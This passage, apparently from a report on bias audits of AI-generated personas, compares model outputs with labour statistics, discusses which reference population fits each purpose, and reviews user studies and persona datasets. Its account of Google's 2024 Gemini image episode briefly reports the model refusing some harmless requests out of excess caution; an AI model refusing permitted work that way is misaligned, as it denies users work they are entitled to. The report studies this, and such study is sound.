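| 87% | 5% | 0.82 | 0 and 0 |
| 46% | 46% | 0 | −41 and +41 |
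| 90% | 90% | 0 | +3 and +85 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | +13 and −5 |

A set in which 90% of construction labourers are women gets a perfect score if the other job has the same share, because V measures only differences between occupations. If all the personas in both jobs were women, V would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero. The method therefore does have a reference, an imaginary population in which every occupation has the same mix of people.

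The audit repeatedly asked 12 models to "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", removed duplicates and kept 10,000 personas per model. It rescaled V to make tables of different sizes comparable, and labelled scores above 1 "very high bias". Averaged over 16 pairs of attributes, GPT-4o scored 0.68 and GPT-5 scored 0.95. For gender and occupation alone, they scored 0.94 and 1.07. GPT-5's higher scores could mean that it exaggerates real patterns more or that it copies them more faithfully, and V doesn't show which. The scores also don't predict what a user gets from separate requests, because the models wrote 20 personas together and the prompt asked for diversity.

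The method is most useful for attributes without official figures. Table 11 has no column for sexual orientation, but the audit could still compare groups of personas. In GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models, 9.5% of gay personas and 10.2% of heterosexual ones worked in IT. In the GPT-5 models, the figures were 22.3% and 16.7%. Whatever the true shares are, the GPT-5 personas show a new association between being gay and working in IT.

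### Models, prompts and references

In English texts about workers, recent chat models usually produce a higher share of women than the workforce contains, but they still mostly portray men in the most male-dominated manual jobs. In an early audit, *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024), ChatGPT wrote about a day in the life of people in 66 occupations, and 66% of the main characters were women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, at least 80% of the stories were about women in 35 of 106 occupations and about men in five. Gadhia and colleagues found that the odds of a carpenter being female were 0.006 times those of an artist being female. Such extremes can persist despite an overall shift towards women, because tripling the odds in an occupation with 2% women raises their share by only about four percentage points.

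The type of prompt can change whether a model produces mostly women or mostly men. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B gave most workers female identities in stories and biographies. But when Amidei and colleagues asked the same two models to invent people from completed personality questionnaires, without naming an occupation, most of the personas were men. This reversal can be seen without a reference population, because the majority gender itself changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced mostly women from the same questionnaires, so the result also depends on the model.

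Image generators may behave differently from text models. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job title. BLS publishes the share of women for eight of these 11, and in seven of them that share is above the 47.1% average for all workers. Midjourney therefore reproduced gender stereotypes but not the surplus of women seen in text models. *Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several languages and concluded that gender bias depends on the language, the model and the context.

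The choice of reference matters less for gender, at least among the references auditors have used. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, it changed the average gap by five points, while models differed by up to 15 points. The reference can matter more for race, because overlapping categories alone can create a false gap of that size.

The newest language model in these comparisons with BLS data is OLMo 3, from late 2025. Later models could differ considerably. For example, Mickel and colleagues found that in mostly male occupations, GPT-3.5 often produced few women, while its successor, GPT-4o-mini, was more likely to produce a majority of women.

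## Which population to compare with, by purpose

In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 made 85% of its software developer personas women. That is far above women's share of working American developers, about 20%, and also above their 51% share of the population aged 16 and over. Most results are less clear, because if a model makes a third of its developers women, an auditor can report too many, too few or about the right number, depending on the reference.

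### Eight possible references

| Reference | Question | Source of the data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed in the occupation | Do the personas resemble the people who do this job? | Labour force surveys such as the CPS | Leaves out students, retired people and second jobs |
| All workers | Do personas in many jobs add up to a realistic workforce? | The same surveys | Hides differences between occupations |
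| All residents | Do the characters resemble the general public? | Censuses and population estimates | Blames the model for differences that exist in the labour market |
| Recent entrants or graduates | Do the personas resemble people starting this career? | Education statistics, surveys that record age | Many graduates never enter the occupation |
| Workers in another country or worldwide | Do the personas suit a place outside the United States? | National statistical offices, international agencies | Countries define occupations differently |
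| Users of a product | Do the personas resemble the people a team designs for? | Customer records, user surveys | Leaves out people whom the product failed to attract |
| People described in the training text | Does the model exaggerate what it learned from? | Counts in the training data, if public | Counts a famous person many times |
| Equal shares | Does every group get the same visibility? | None needed | Depends on the number of categories |

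The figure for all workers suits a prompt that names no job, such as "a worker in the United States". If the personas cover many named jobs, the auditor has to weight each job by the number of people in it before comparing the personas with that figure.

No official source describes a product's users, so a company has to rely on its own records or on a survey that some users will ignore. Suppose 12% of a code editor's users are women. Personas that match this figure would help the company serve its current users, but not find out why other female developers chose a different editor.

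With two gender groups, equal shares make women 50% of the personas, close to their 51% share of residents. If the auditor counts nonbinary people as a third group, each group's share falls to 33%. For race, equal shares can be very far from any real population. Five equal groups would make American Indians and Alaska Natives 20% of the personas, although they are about 1% of the US labour force.

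### Software developers compared with seven references

In the BLS tables for 2025, women are 20.3% of software developers, 47.1% of people in work (76.9 million of 163.5 million), and 51.2% of civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions (140.2 million of 273.7 million).

Most European figures come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Women made up 19.5% of the EU's information and communication technology (ICT) specialists in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *ICT specialist employment in Cyprus dips, gender gap persists*, 2026) and 16.6% of employed people with an ICT education that year (The Brussels Times, *ICT education sees EU progress in quantity but declines in equality*). They made up 33.5% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2023 (EU Code Week, *The quiet leaders*, 2026).

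Suppose that a model describes 1,000 software developers and makes 340 of them women. The table compares this invented result, and Gemini's real one, with each reference:

| Reference | Women | Gap for the invented model (34%) | Gap for Gemini (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people with an ICT education, EU, 2025 | 16.6% | +17.4 | +68 |
| ICT specialists, EU, 2025 | 19.5% | +14.5 | +66 |
| Software developers, US, 2025 | 20.3% | +13.7 | +65 |
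| STEM graduates, EU, 2023 | 33.5% | +0.5 | +52 |
| All workers, US, 2025 | 47.1% | −13.1 | +38 |
| Equal shares of women and men | 50.0% | −16.0 | +35 |
| Residents aged 16 and over, US, 2025 | 51.2% | −17.2 | +34 |

The invented model produces too many women compared with working developers, about the right number compared with STEM graduates, and too few compared with all workers or all residents. The margin of error for 1,000 personas is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain why the model produces too many women in one comparison and too few in another. Gemini produces too many women in every comparison.

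The close match with STEM graduates means little for developers, because STEM also includes the natural sciences. Among employed people who studied ICT, the share of women is only half as large as among STEM graduates. An auditor who chose the reference after seeing the results could probably find a favourable one.

Two gaps for the same personas always differ by the distance between the two references:

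gap from residents = gap from developers + (developers − residents)

−17.2 = 13.7 + (20.3 − 51.2) = 13.7 − 30.9

The −30.9 describes the US labour market and is the same for every model. This kind of comparison is useful for showing under-representation in a workforce. The European Commission, for example, argues that women are under-represented in ICT, since they are 51% of the EU population but only one in five ICT specialists. But an auditor who reported −17.2 as the model's own bias would be combining a surplus of women in the model's personas with a larger shortage of women in the workforce.

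Changing the reference population can also change which model looks best. A model whose developer personas are 15% women is closer to real developers than one whose developer personas are 34% women, but further from the resident population.

In this example, errors in measuring a given population matter much less than the choice of population. Data USA's *Software developers* puts women at 18.6% of US developers in 2024, 1.7 points below the BLS figure for 2025. Women's share of the EU's ICT specialists in 2024 is 19.5% in EU Reporter (2025) and 19% in Eurofound's *IT sector in focus*. The seven references in the table, which cover different populations, span almost 35 points.

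### From purpose to reference

If the personas are meant to describe a real place and time, the reference should be the people who did the job there at that time. Someone who generates fictional employees for a realistic 2025 US personnel database should compare them with Table 11, or with the staff of similar firms. This standard applies only to a set of personas, because one persona of a female developer is as accurate as one of a male developer, since both exist.

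A researcher who wants to know whether a model exaggerates its training data needs a count from that data. The workforce gap has two parts:

M − W = (M − T) + (T − W)

M is the share of women among the personas, W their share in the workforce, and T their share among the workers described in the training text. Suppose that T is 12% for software developers. The invented model's gap is then

34 − 20.3 = (34 − 12) + (12 − 20.3) = 22 − 8.3 = +13.7

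Women make up a smaller share of developers in the text than in the workforce, and a larger share in the model's output than in either. Another model that made 12% of its developers women would match its text exactly but still have a workforce gap of −8.3 points. Comparing a model with BLS data alone therefore cannot show whether it amplified a bias in its text or copied it.

T is hard to measure. According to *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, OLMo 3's fine-tuning data contain slightly more female words than male ones, but most of the workers mentioned are men. The count of workers is more relevant to personas.

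Even that count is incomplete. A classifier labelled each worker from up to 480 tokens around the mention, but it read only the users' messages, while fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to imitate the replies. The fine-tuning data are also much smaller than the text a base model learns from. Thaler and colleagues (2026), cited by Gadhia and colleagues, examined this larger text for an earlier OLMo model. They found that the base model amplified the text's associations between gender and occupation, and that later training partly reduced the disparities. When a model's training data are secret, nobody outside the company that trained it can make such a comparison.

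For product design, the reference should be the people who will use the product. Table 11 is a poor substitute even if all the users write software, because it leaves out students, hobbyists and anyone who programs only in a second job. A team planning a product for next year's beginners might prefer figures on recent entrants. A team looking for problems that affect a small group needs enough personas from that group to see a pattern, so it may reasonably make the group a larger share of its personas than it is of any real population.

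If a publisher commissioning pictures and stories for a careers textbook wants girls and boys to see themselves equally often in every job, equal shares are the right reference. A gap from 50% shows how far the personas are from the publisher's aim, but it isn't evidence that the model is factually wrong. Measuring the gap also doesn't show whether equal visibility is a good aim.

### Prompts that name no country

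A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify a country or a date. Gadhia and colleagues began their prompts with "Think of someone who is a", followed by the occupation, and never mentioned the United States, but they compared the results with US figures for 2025. Van der Linden and colleagues added "in the United States" to their prompt. Those words rule out Swiss or worldwide statistics, but they don't specify the year or whether the doctor might be retired or work part-time.

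Two common reasons are given for treating US figures as the default when a prompt names no country. The first is that the prompts are in English and much English text online is American, so the model probably depicts American workers more often than workers from any other country. This is a guess about the personas, and an auditor can check it. The second is convenience, since few countries publish such a detailed table for free, but that has no bearing on which population is relevant. Neither reason takes account of where the readers live.

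To check the guess, the auditor can ask for a place of residence in each persona, or look for cities and currencies in the text. If the personas live in several countries, the reference becomes a weighted average:

reference = Σ cₖ sₖ

Here cₖ is the proportion of personas who live in country k, and sₖ is the share of women in the occupation there. According to EU Reporter, women's share of ICT specialists in 2024 ranged from 13.0% in Czechia to 27.6% in Estonia. If 70% of the personas lived in Estonia and 30% in Czechia, the reference would be 23.2%. Adding a field for residence might change the personas, so where the existing text mentions a place of residence, it is safer to use that.

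The choice of country changes the conclusion for some models but not others. A model that makes 34% of its ICT specialists women exceeds the share in every EU country. A model that makes 22% of them women is 9.0 points above Czechia's share and 5.6 points below Estonia's, so the auditor cannot call it too high or too low without naming a country.

US figures are therefore a reasonable default if most of the personas turn out to be American, or if the audit concerns American readers. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to prefer them to another country's figures. The choice of country is less of a concern for the general surplus of women that Gadhia and colleagues found, because a similar audit using Swiss statistics also found one.

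### Job titles and occupational codes

Even within one country, the word in a prompt may not match a row in the table. Many people use "programmer" and "software developer" interchangeably, but BLS has a row for each:

| Row in Table 11, 2025 | Employed | Women | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 381,000 | 18.5% | 69.1% | 20.9% |
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 20.3% | 51.9% | 39.8% |
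| Web developers | 66,000 | 36.8% | 80.3% | 8.4% |

The choice between the first two rows has little effect on a gender comparison but a large effect on a race comparison. If 30% of a model's programmers were Asian, that share would be 9 points above the first row and 10 points below the second. Gadhia and colleagues matched "programmer" to the first row, the literal match, although the second row covers six times as many people. Their audit covered only gender, so this choice made little difference to their results.

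"Doctor" is harder to match. BLS puts most physicians in a row called "Other physicians", which is 41.7% women. It has separate rows for surgeons (25.9%), emergency physicians and radiologists, but the last two groups are too small for it to publish their shares. The "Other physicians" and surgeons rows combined are 40.5% women. The American Community Survey table on Census Reporter has a single row for physicians and surgeons, so an auditor who switched sources would also change the population used for comparison. A persona called "doctor" could also be a dentist or hold a doctorate in history, and only the persona's text would show which meaning applies.

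Categories differ even more between countries. The EU's ICT specialists, 19.5% of whom are women, are a much broader group than US software developers, 20.3% of whom are women. The EU category covers people who can develop, operate and maintain ICT systems and who do this as the main part of their job. A closer US equivalent would combine all the computer occupations with published shares in Table 11, from developers to support staff. Women make up about 25.5% of that group, six percentage points more than in the EU category.

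A difference can also shrink when the categories match better. Women were 40.5% of scientists and engineers in the EU in 2024, according to Engineers Ireland's *Ireland records high share of female engineers and scientists*, but 19.3% of the US architecture and engineering group in 2025. Adding the US group for life, physical and social science raises the US figure to 29.4%, which removes about half of the difference. The remaining 11 points could reflect real differences or further mismatches between the categories.

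### New entrants and the date of the text

An occupation's present workforce includes people hired over several decades. If women's share of new entrants has risen steadily from 10% to 30% over 40 years, and everyone stays for 40 years, women are 20% of the workforce but 30% of the newest recruits. Personas generated from a prompt for "a junior developer" should be compared with the newest recruits. The same applies to a prompt for "a developer" if nearly all the personas are in their twenties.

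Figures by age are a rough substitute for figures on entrants. In one set of employment data on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, women were 16.2% of IT employees aged 45 to 54 and 19.1% of those aged 35 to 44. In each of the four IT occupations covered, women's share was highest at ages 25 to 34. Among that age group, it was just under 30% in systems analysis, consultancy and sales, and 22.6% in computer science. The pattern may mean that more women are entering these jobs, but it would also appear if women left them earlier than men.

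Among US software developers, the share of women probably differs only modestly between younger and older workers. Data USA reports an average age of 38.3 for women and 39.3 for men. If developers under 35 are 29 on average and the rest are 46, having 50% of the women and 44% of the men under 35 would produce this one-year difference. Women would then be about 21% of the younger developers and 17% of the older ones.

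The year of the figures can also matter. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their doctors with a figure of 46% women for 2023, while the main physicians' row is 41.7% for 2025. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the fall could be chance, but using the later figure would still change the gap between the same personas and the reference by about four points. The number of employed people in the EU with an ICT education grew by 5.1% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of women among them fell by 2.6%, which implies that women's share fell from about 17.9% to 16.6%. By contrast, the share of women among ICT specialists rose by only three points in the ten years to 2025.

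Training text covers a much longer period than any single edition of a table, and a novel published in 2020 may describe a law firm in 1950. To find out what the model learned from, the auditor would need to average the workforce over the years the text describes, weighted by how often it describes each year. If half the text about lawyers described 2020 and half described 2025, the reference share of women would be the average of 37.4% and 42.9%, or about 40%. A model that made 40% of its lawyers women would match that average but would be about three points too low for 2025. Nobody has published such weights for a commercial model.

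The date of the reference matters mainly for occupations that have changed quickly. It matters little for the US workforce as a whole. Women's share of all US workers was 44.1% in 1985, 46.4% in 2000 and 47.1% in 2025, so using a figure from the wrong decade would change the gap by at most three points.

The right year again depends on the purpose. Personas meant to be accurate should match the year they are supposed to live in, even if the model's training ended earlier. A study of amplification should use the period that the text describes, and a product team should use the period when people will use the product.

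### What an audit should report

Readers can judge a gap only if they know what the auditor compared. Five details are enough in most cases: the population, the year, the categories, the uncertainty, and the result with a second reference. For Gemini's software developers, the report could look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Employed civilians aged 16 and over in the US whose main job is software developer |
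| Year | Average for 2023 |
| Categories | Women and men |
| Uncertainty | About two points either way for the workers, less than one for the personas |
| Result | 85% of the personas and 20% of the workers are women, a gap of +65 points |
| Second reference | All US workers in 2023, 46.9% women, a gap of +38 points |

The margin of error for the personas covers only variation between repeats of the same prompt. For race, the auditor should state how they counted people who are both Hispanic and White. If the prompt names no country, the auditor should also report where the personas appear to live.

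The second reference population should suit a different purpose from the first. Another survey of the same workers would check the measurement, but not whether the conclusion depends on the choice of population. The auditor should choose both references before counting the personas, which removes the temptation to search for a favourable one. It also helps to publish the share among the personas as well as the gap, so that readers with other purposes can subtract their own reference.

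If both gaps have the same sign, as they do for Gemini, the auditor can say that the model produces too many women by either standard. If the signs differ, as they do for the invented model, the auditor can claim only that the model produces a higher share of women than among working US developers and a lower share than in the whole workforce.

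## Whether personas should mirror the workforce

An audit can show that 85% of the software developer personas Gemini 2.5 generates are women, but not what that share should be. Even correct official statistics covering the right people would not settle this. Personas could mirror the workforce, show every group equally often, show more of the people who are rare in a job, or follow a setting that users can see and change. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) gives the example of a request for ten pictures of chief executives. One picture would show a woman if the set followed labour statistics, five would if men and women had equal shares, and all ten might under a policy of actively promoting women.

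### The case for mirroring

A reader who meets 20 invented developers, four of them women, gets a roughly accurate idea of the profession's gender balance, but would get a false one if ten were women. People learn from examples without checking them, which is a good reason to make the examples accurate. Following a published table also limits AI companies' discretion. A company that sets its own shares has to defend each one, while a company that uses BLS figures can cite a source, though it still has to choose the population.

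Mirroring also seems to be popular. Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans to estimate the gender split in six categories of people, including chief executives, firefighters, nurses and thieves. They included nine unrelated questions to disguise the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to all women, and chose the most appropriate. In 26% of cases, the choice exactly matched the participant's own estimate. Only 5% chose an even split, and 12% chose a picture in which the usual majority gender was the minority. Another 14% chose a picture with only the majority gender, perhaps because they were thinking of a typical example.

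On average, both women and men preferred splits much closer to their estimates than to 50%. This is weaker support for following BLS than it seems, because participants' preferences still differed from their estimates, and their estimates could be far from the official figures. For chief executives, participants estimated 80% men on average and preferred about 66%. About 64% of them chose a picture with fewer men than they thought realistic, although a few may have forgotten their estimate. For nurses, participants estimated 24% men and preferred about 34%, while men were under 9% of nurses in the BLS data that Chen and colleagues used. A model that satisfied these users would not match Table 11. Richter and colleagues add that users' preferences cannot settle what is ethically right.

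The main objection to mirroring is that output matching BLS "can naturalize inequities", as Van der Linden and colleagues warn. If nearly every invented electrician is a man, readers may conclude that women are unsuited to the work, when the cause may be hiring practices or advice at school. A character in a story comes without the explanation that usually accompanies a statistic in a report.

Defenders of mirroring can answer that evenly split personas would hide an imbalance without correcting it. The European Commission's case that women are under-represented in ICT, for example, depends on figures that show the gap. Someone who had met equal numbers of women and men in every story might see nothing to change. An experiment could test which effect is stronger by giving one group personas that match the workforce and another group an even split, then asking both groups why the real workforce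 looks as it does and whether that is fair. Existing experiments have mostly measured what people believe about jobs and whom they would choose for them, not whether they think the present split is natural.

### Equal shares and extra visibility

The case for equal shares is that personas are invented, so they need not match the actual workforce. Groups benefit from appearing in stories, textbooks and example data, and past hiring is a poor reason to give one group more of that benefit than another.

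Equal shares can misinform people, however. For *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, researchers generated 100 pictures of each of four kinds of hospital leader with each of three image generators, and compared them with real US hospitals. Google's Imagen came close to an even split overall, with 50.3% men, while OpenAI's DALL-E drew mostly men:

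| Share of men | Real hospitals | Imagen | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 73.2% | 68% | 100% |
| Chief financial officers | 65.2% | 42% | 100% |
| Chief medical officers | 85.7% | 53% | 100% |
| Chief nursing officers | 9.4% | 38% | 46% |

DALL-E's pictures hide the women who hold three of these posts. Imagen's pictures mislead in the other direction. They show women in 47% of chief medical officer posts, when the real figure is 14%, so a viewer would see little sign of a barrier to women. Van der Linden and colleagues use the term "diversity washing" for portrayals that signal inclusion without reflecting real proportions.

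How serious this is depends on how equal shares are meant to help. If the hope is that a girl will take up programming because she believes half of developers are women, the method relies on a false belief, which she will probably lose in her first job. If she only needs to see that women can do the work, nobody has to misjudge the numbers. But then a few women among the developers might be enough, and anyone who reads many personas would see a few even if the personas mirrored the workforce.

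Many users read only a handful. With women at 20.3%, five independently generated developers include no woman 32% of the time, compared with 3% of the time under equal shares. For smaller groups the problem is worse. Black workers are 3.5% of biological scientists in Table 11, so a design team would have to generate 85 mirrored personas for a 95% chance of getting at least one Black scientist:

1 − 0.965⁸⁵ ≈ 0.95

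This is the best argument for deliberately overrepresenting rare groups. A design team can do so without misleading itself because it can weight its conclusions by each group's true share, as in a stratified survey, but readers of a story don't have those weights.

Richter and colleagues also cite a proposal to over-represent some groups temporarily, for instance in advertisements, to raise awareness of discrimination. Such a policy needs rules for when to stop and which groups qualify. Men are only 13% of nursing assistants, so a policy based on rarity would over-represent them, but one meant to compensate for past exclusion from well-paid work would have no obvious reason to.

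### A setting that users can see

A personnel database, a careers textbook and a usability test need different mixes of personas, so a company could let users choose. Kay and colleagues described three designs for image search but declined to recommend one. The designs would exaggerate stereotypes, match BLS figures or move towards equal numbers of men and women. One of the researchers, Sean Munson, said in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) that he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices". Richter and colleagues similarly want designers who depart from users' expectations to state their value judgements openly.

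The difficulty is that most users will probably never open the setting, so the company's default still determines most personas. The explanation may not reach people who read a finished story, because they don't see which setting its author used. An adjustable system would also let some users leave groups out altogether, which a company might not want to allow.

### What altered pictures do to viewers

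The charge that accurate sets entrench inequality and the charge that inaccurate ones misinform both assume that people change their minds after seeing who does a job. Kay and colleagues tested this with US participants recruited online, who first estimated the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, the participants saw eight image search results for an occupation they had rated, with the share of women altered. They picked one for an imaginary business presentation and then gave a new estimate. Questions about the job's prestige and typical education helped to disguise the purpose. The results fitted

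new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

The paper summarises this as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread because it is the difference, in percentage points, between seeing only men and seeing only women. Going from two women in the eight pictures to four would raise the estimate by about 1.8 points (0.070 × 25), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.9. The paper does not state how many people took part, but judging by its test statistics, there were about 200 pairs of estimates.

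The effect may be small partly because participants already knew a good deal. Their first estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation in the BLS shares. They also saw the pictures only once and answered immediately afterwards. Kay and colleagues suggest that years of exposure could have a larger effect, but they did not test this.

In another part of the study, participants preferred search results that fitted the occupation's stereotype, so an even split between men and women could seem worse at first. Kay and colleagues expected this to fade if people's ideas about the job changed. They also found that pictures of the less common gender in an occupation tended to look less professional, and some pictures of female construction workers were sexualised. Adding more sexualised pictures would raise the share of women in the results without helping women in construction.

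Pictures may have more influence when people know little about a job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans image search results for four obscure trades, including peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). The results showed either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people who saw the balanced results were more likely to think that women dominated the trade, and chose to hire more women. The effect therefore extended beyond beliefs to hiring choices, although these were hypothetical and participants had almost no other information about the trades.

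AI-generated pictures can have similar effects. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had the image generator Stable Diffusion draw financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. They repeatedly showed 100 participants photographs of six people of different races and genders and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI pictures, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is seven percentage points, with a 95% interval of one to 13.

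Glickman and Sharot also found some support for accuracy as a goal. When people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while practice with a biased one made their estimates more biased. The experiment did not test ambition or fairness, so it supports mirroring only if the aim is correct beliefs.

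Other research has looked at whether people feel they would belong in an occupation. *An Image of Society* found that image search results showed 42% women for a field that was 50% women, and 16% people of colour for a field that was 22% people of colour. When participants saw results with different proportions of each group, those proportions affected their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging, as did their own race and gender. The effect on belonging supports the case for greater visibility, because it need not depend on a false belief about who works in the occupation. In politics, Rohrbach et al. (2026) suggest that misjudging how many politicians come from minority groups affects how viable people think such candidates are, but their mediation analysis cannot easily exclude other causes.

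### From pictures to written personas

Written descriptions may affect people less than pictures do. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Images with news text on a scale from −1 (women only) to 1 (men only). Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.08 in BLS data, 0.15 in the images and 0 in the text. The first two figures correspond to about 54% and 57.5% men. The text figure can't be converted to a percentage because it measures how closely the words for a job are associated with words for women and men.

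They then recruited 450 Americans for an experiment, of whom 423 finished. An image group looked up 22 occupations in Google Images and uploaded a picture of each, while a text group used Google News and uploaded descriptions. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in the text or control group, regardless of which gender they favoured. The text and control groups differed by 0.001. The image group also showed more implicit bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

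Written personas may still have an effect, because a persona normally states gender, whereas a news article about surveyors may never mention it. Among participants who uploaded something gendered, the average strength of association was 0.41 with pictures and 0.35 with text, so pictures seemed to have more influence even when the text was equally explicit. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose what to upload.

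*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) provides more direct evidence about AI-generated text. In this experiment, participants read a biography and wrote an essay recommending an occupation for its subject. The recommendation fitted the subject's gender stereotype in 71.4% of essays written after exposure to a biased language model, compared with 45.0% in the control group and 39.0% with a neutral model. People in the neutral-model group recommended typically male occupations for 62% of men and 60% of women, so their low figure doesn't simply reflect an absence of stereotypes.

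An effect of 26 points over the control group is much larger than those in the picture experiments, but a writing assistant influences the recommendation that the researchers measured, while a set of personas only provides examples. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also tested a kind of advice. Participants chose words to describe the character of people in photographs, while a simulated AI recommended traits that reinforced, neutralised or challenged gender stereotypes. As the title indicates, these recommendations could reverse a bias as well as amplify it.

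None of these experiments showed people sets of written personas with different shares of women and then measured their beliefs about the job. The picture effects would probably have the same direction with personas, because a persona identifies a woman as clearly as a photograph does. But their size may differ, because people can see the proportion of women at a glance when eight pictures are on one screen, while a user who requests one persona sees no proportion.

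### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

Google had to withdraw an image generator that it had tuned to show a range of people. It had added the feature to its Gemini app three weeks earlier. In the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google's users come from all over the world. He added that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity.

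The tuning also affected prompts that already made clear who the people should be. Raghavan says the app should follow such requests exactly, for example when a user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in particular historical settings. But Gemini depicted people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War. It had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the offensive and biased responses were "completely unacceptable".

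Google's explanation of this episode, which critics of equal shares often cite, concerns where the company applied variety, not how much variety an open request should have. Mirroring the present workforce would cause the same kind of error. Women are 42.9% of lawyers in the 2025 table, and a model that used this share for an American courtroom in 1850 would include female lawyers when there were none. Whatever the target, a system should use it only for attributes that the prompt leaves open. This is hard to do reliably, because a date, a place or a uniform can determine a person's likely gender or ethnicity without stating it.

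### Correcting a model towards BLS shares

Some researchers have tried to make models mirror the workforce. In *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024) compared seven language models with BLS data and then used examples from that data to correct them, which substantially reduced their bias scores. If a bias score measures distance from BLS data, a lower score shows that the correction moved the models closer to that data, but not that the data is the right target.

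Such a correction would help most where a model exaggerates the existing split. A model that makes every software developer a man would start to produce some women. In pictures, the correction would often add women to mostly male jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in the pictures and in the US workforce, but the generators still drew about 12 percentage points more men in stereotypically male professions than BLS reports.

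For written personas, the same correction to match BLS figures would often replace women with men. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, men were the main characters in fewer than 20% of stories for the median occupation, whichever model wrote them. After the correction, the developers in Gemini's stories would go from 85% women to about 20%. People who favour correction because they want women to be more visible may not expect this.

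The correction also has to work one request at a time. To match the table, a model must make each developer a woman with a probability of about 20%, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that stating this target in the prompt is not enough. A separate program could pick the gender at random and pass it to the model, much as Grok 4 did in van der Linden and colleagues' informal test. This would produce the right shares over many requests if the program ran only when the prompt left gender open.

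Even then, the correction would change only the attributes in the table. Biographies could still be stereotyped, and combinations such as Black women could still be missing. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images in which women appeared younger than men across occupations. A model could copy that age gap even if its share of women matched the BLS figure exactly.

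A model corrected to match Table 11 would reproduce the table's errors and odd categories. It would never generate a female brickmason, because the table gives women's share of brickmasons as 0.0%, and it would have no target for optometrists. If a developer mistakenly rescaled the overlapping percentages for housekeepers to add up to 100%, the Hispanic share would fall from 49.8% to 34.4%, and the model would produce too few Hispanic housekeepers.

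A correction also ties the personas to the workforce at one date. A model corrected with the 2020 table would make 37.4% of its lawyers women, 5.5 percentage points below the 2025 figure. Its developer could update the target every year, but the personas would still reflect only changes that had already happened. That suits a realistic personnel database, but the readers of a careers textbook will start work ten years later, in a workforce that even the newest table doesn't describe.

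## Persona sets built to match a census

Some persona sets are meant to represent a whole population. The maker draws each persona's age, sex, education and job from official statistics and has a language model write the rest. A researcher then asks the personas survey questions as if they were respondents. Anyone who publishes the answers as public opinion makes a claim about real people, so the standards of survey research apply even though nobody sampled real people.

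The method goes back to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3 the demographic backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies and had it answer in their place. They called the results "silicon samples". Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, report that the opinions and the correlations between attitudes matched the real data reasonably well. A census-based set needs no participants and can be any size, but researchers are often unclear about how it relates to the population. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 studies published between 2023 and 2025, found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

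### How NVIDIA builds its American personas

The chip company NVIDIA publishes a collection of such sets called Nemotron-Personas. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on the software behind it, the collection covers ten regions with about 2.4 billion inhabitants. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) describes the American set as covering more than 560 occupations and aligned with Census Bureau and BLS statistics. An extended version, documented in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), has nine million personas, nine for each of one million invented adults.

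NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes software that first draws five personality scores and turns each into a phrase such as "Generally reserved". A statistical model then supplies the demographic record, including age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and place of residence. A language model uses all this to write about the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, it writes the nine descriptions, on subjects such as work, money, health and food.

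The demographic attributes have to fit together within each persona as well as having the right totals across the set. If the software drew each attribute separately, it could produce what NVIDIA calls a nonsensical record, such as a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. NVIDIA therefore uses a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies which attributes depend on which others. The software can then draw an education level that suits the person's age and sex, followed by an occupation that suits all three.

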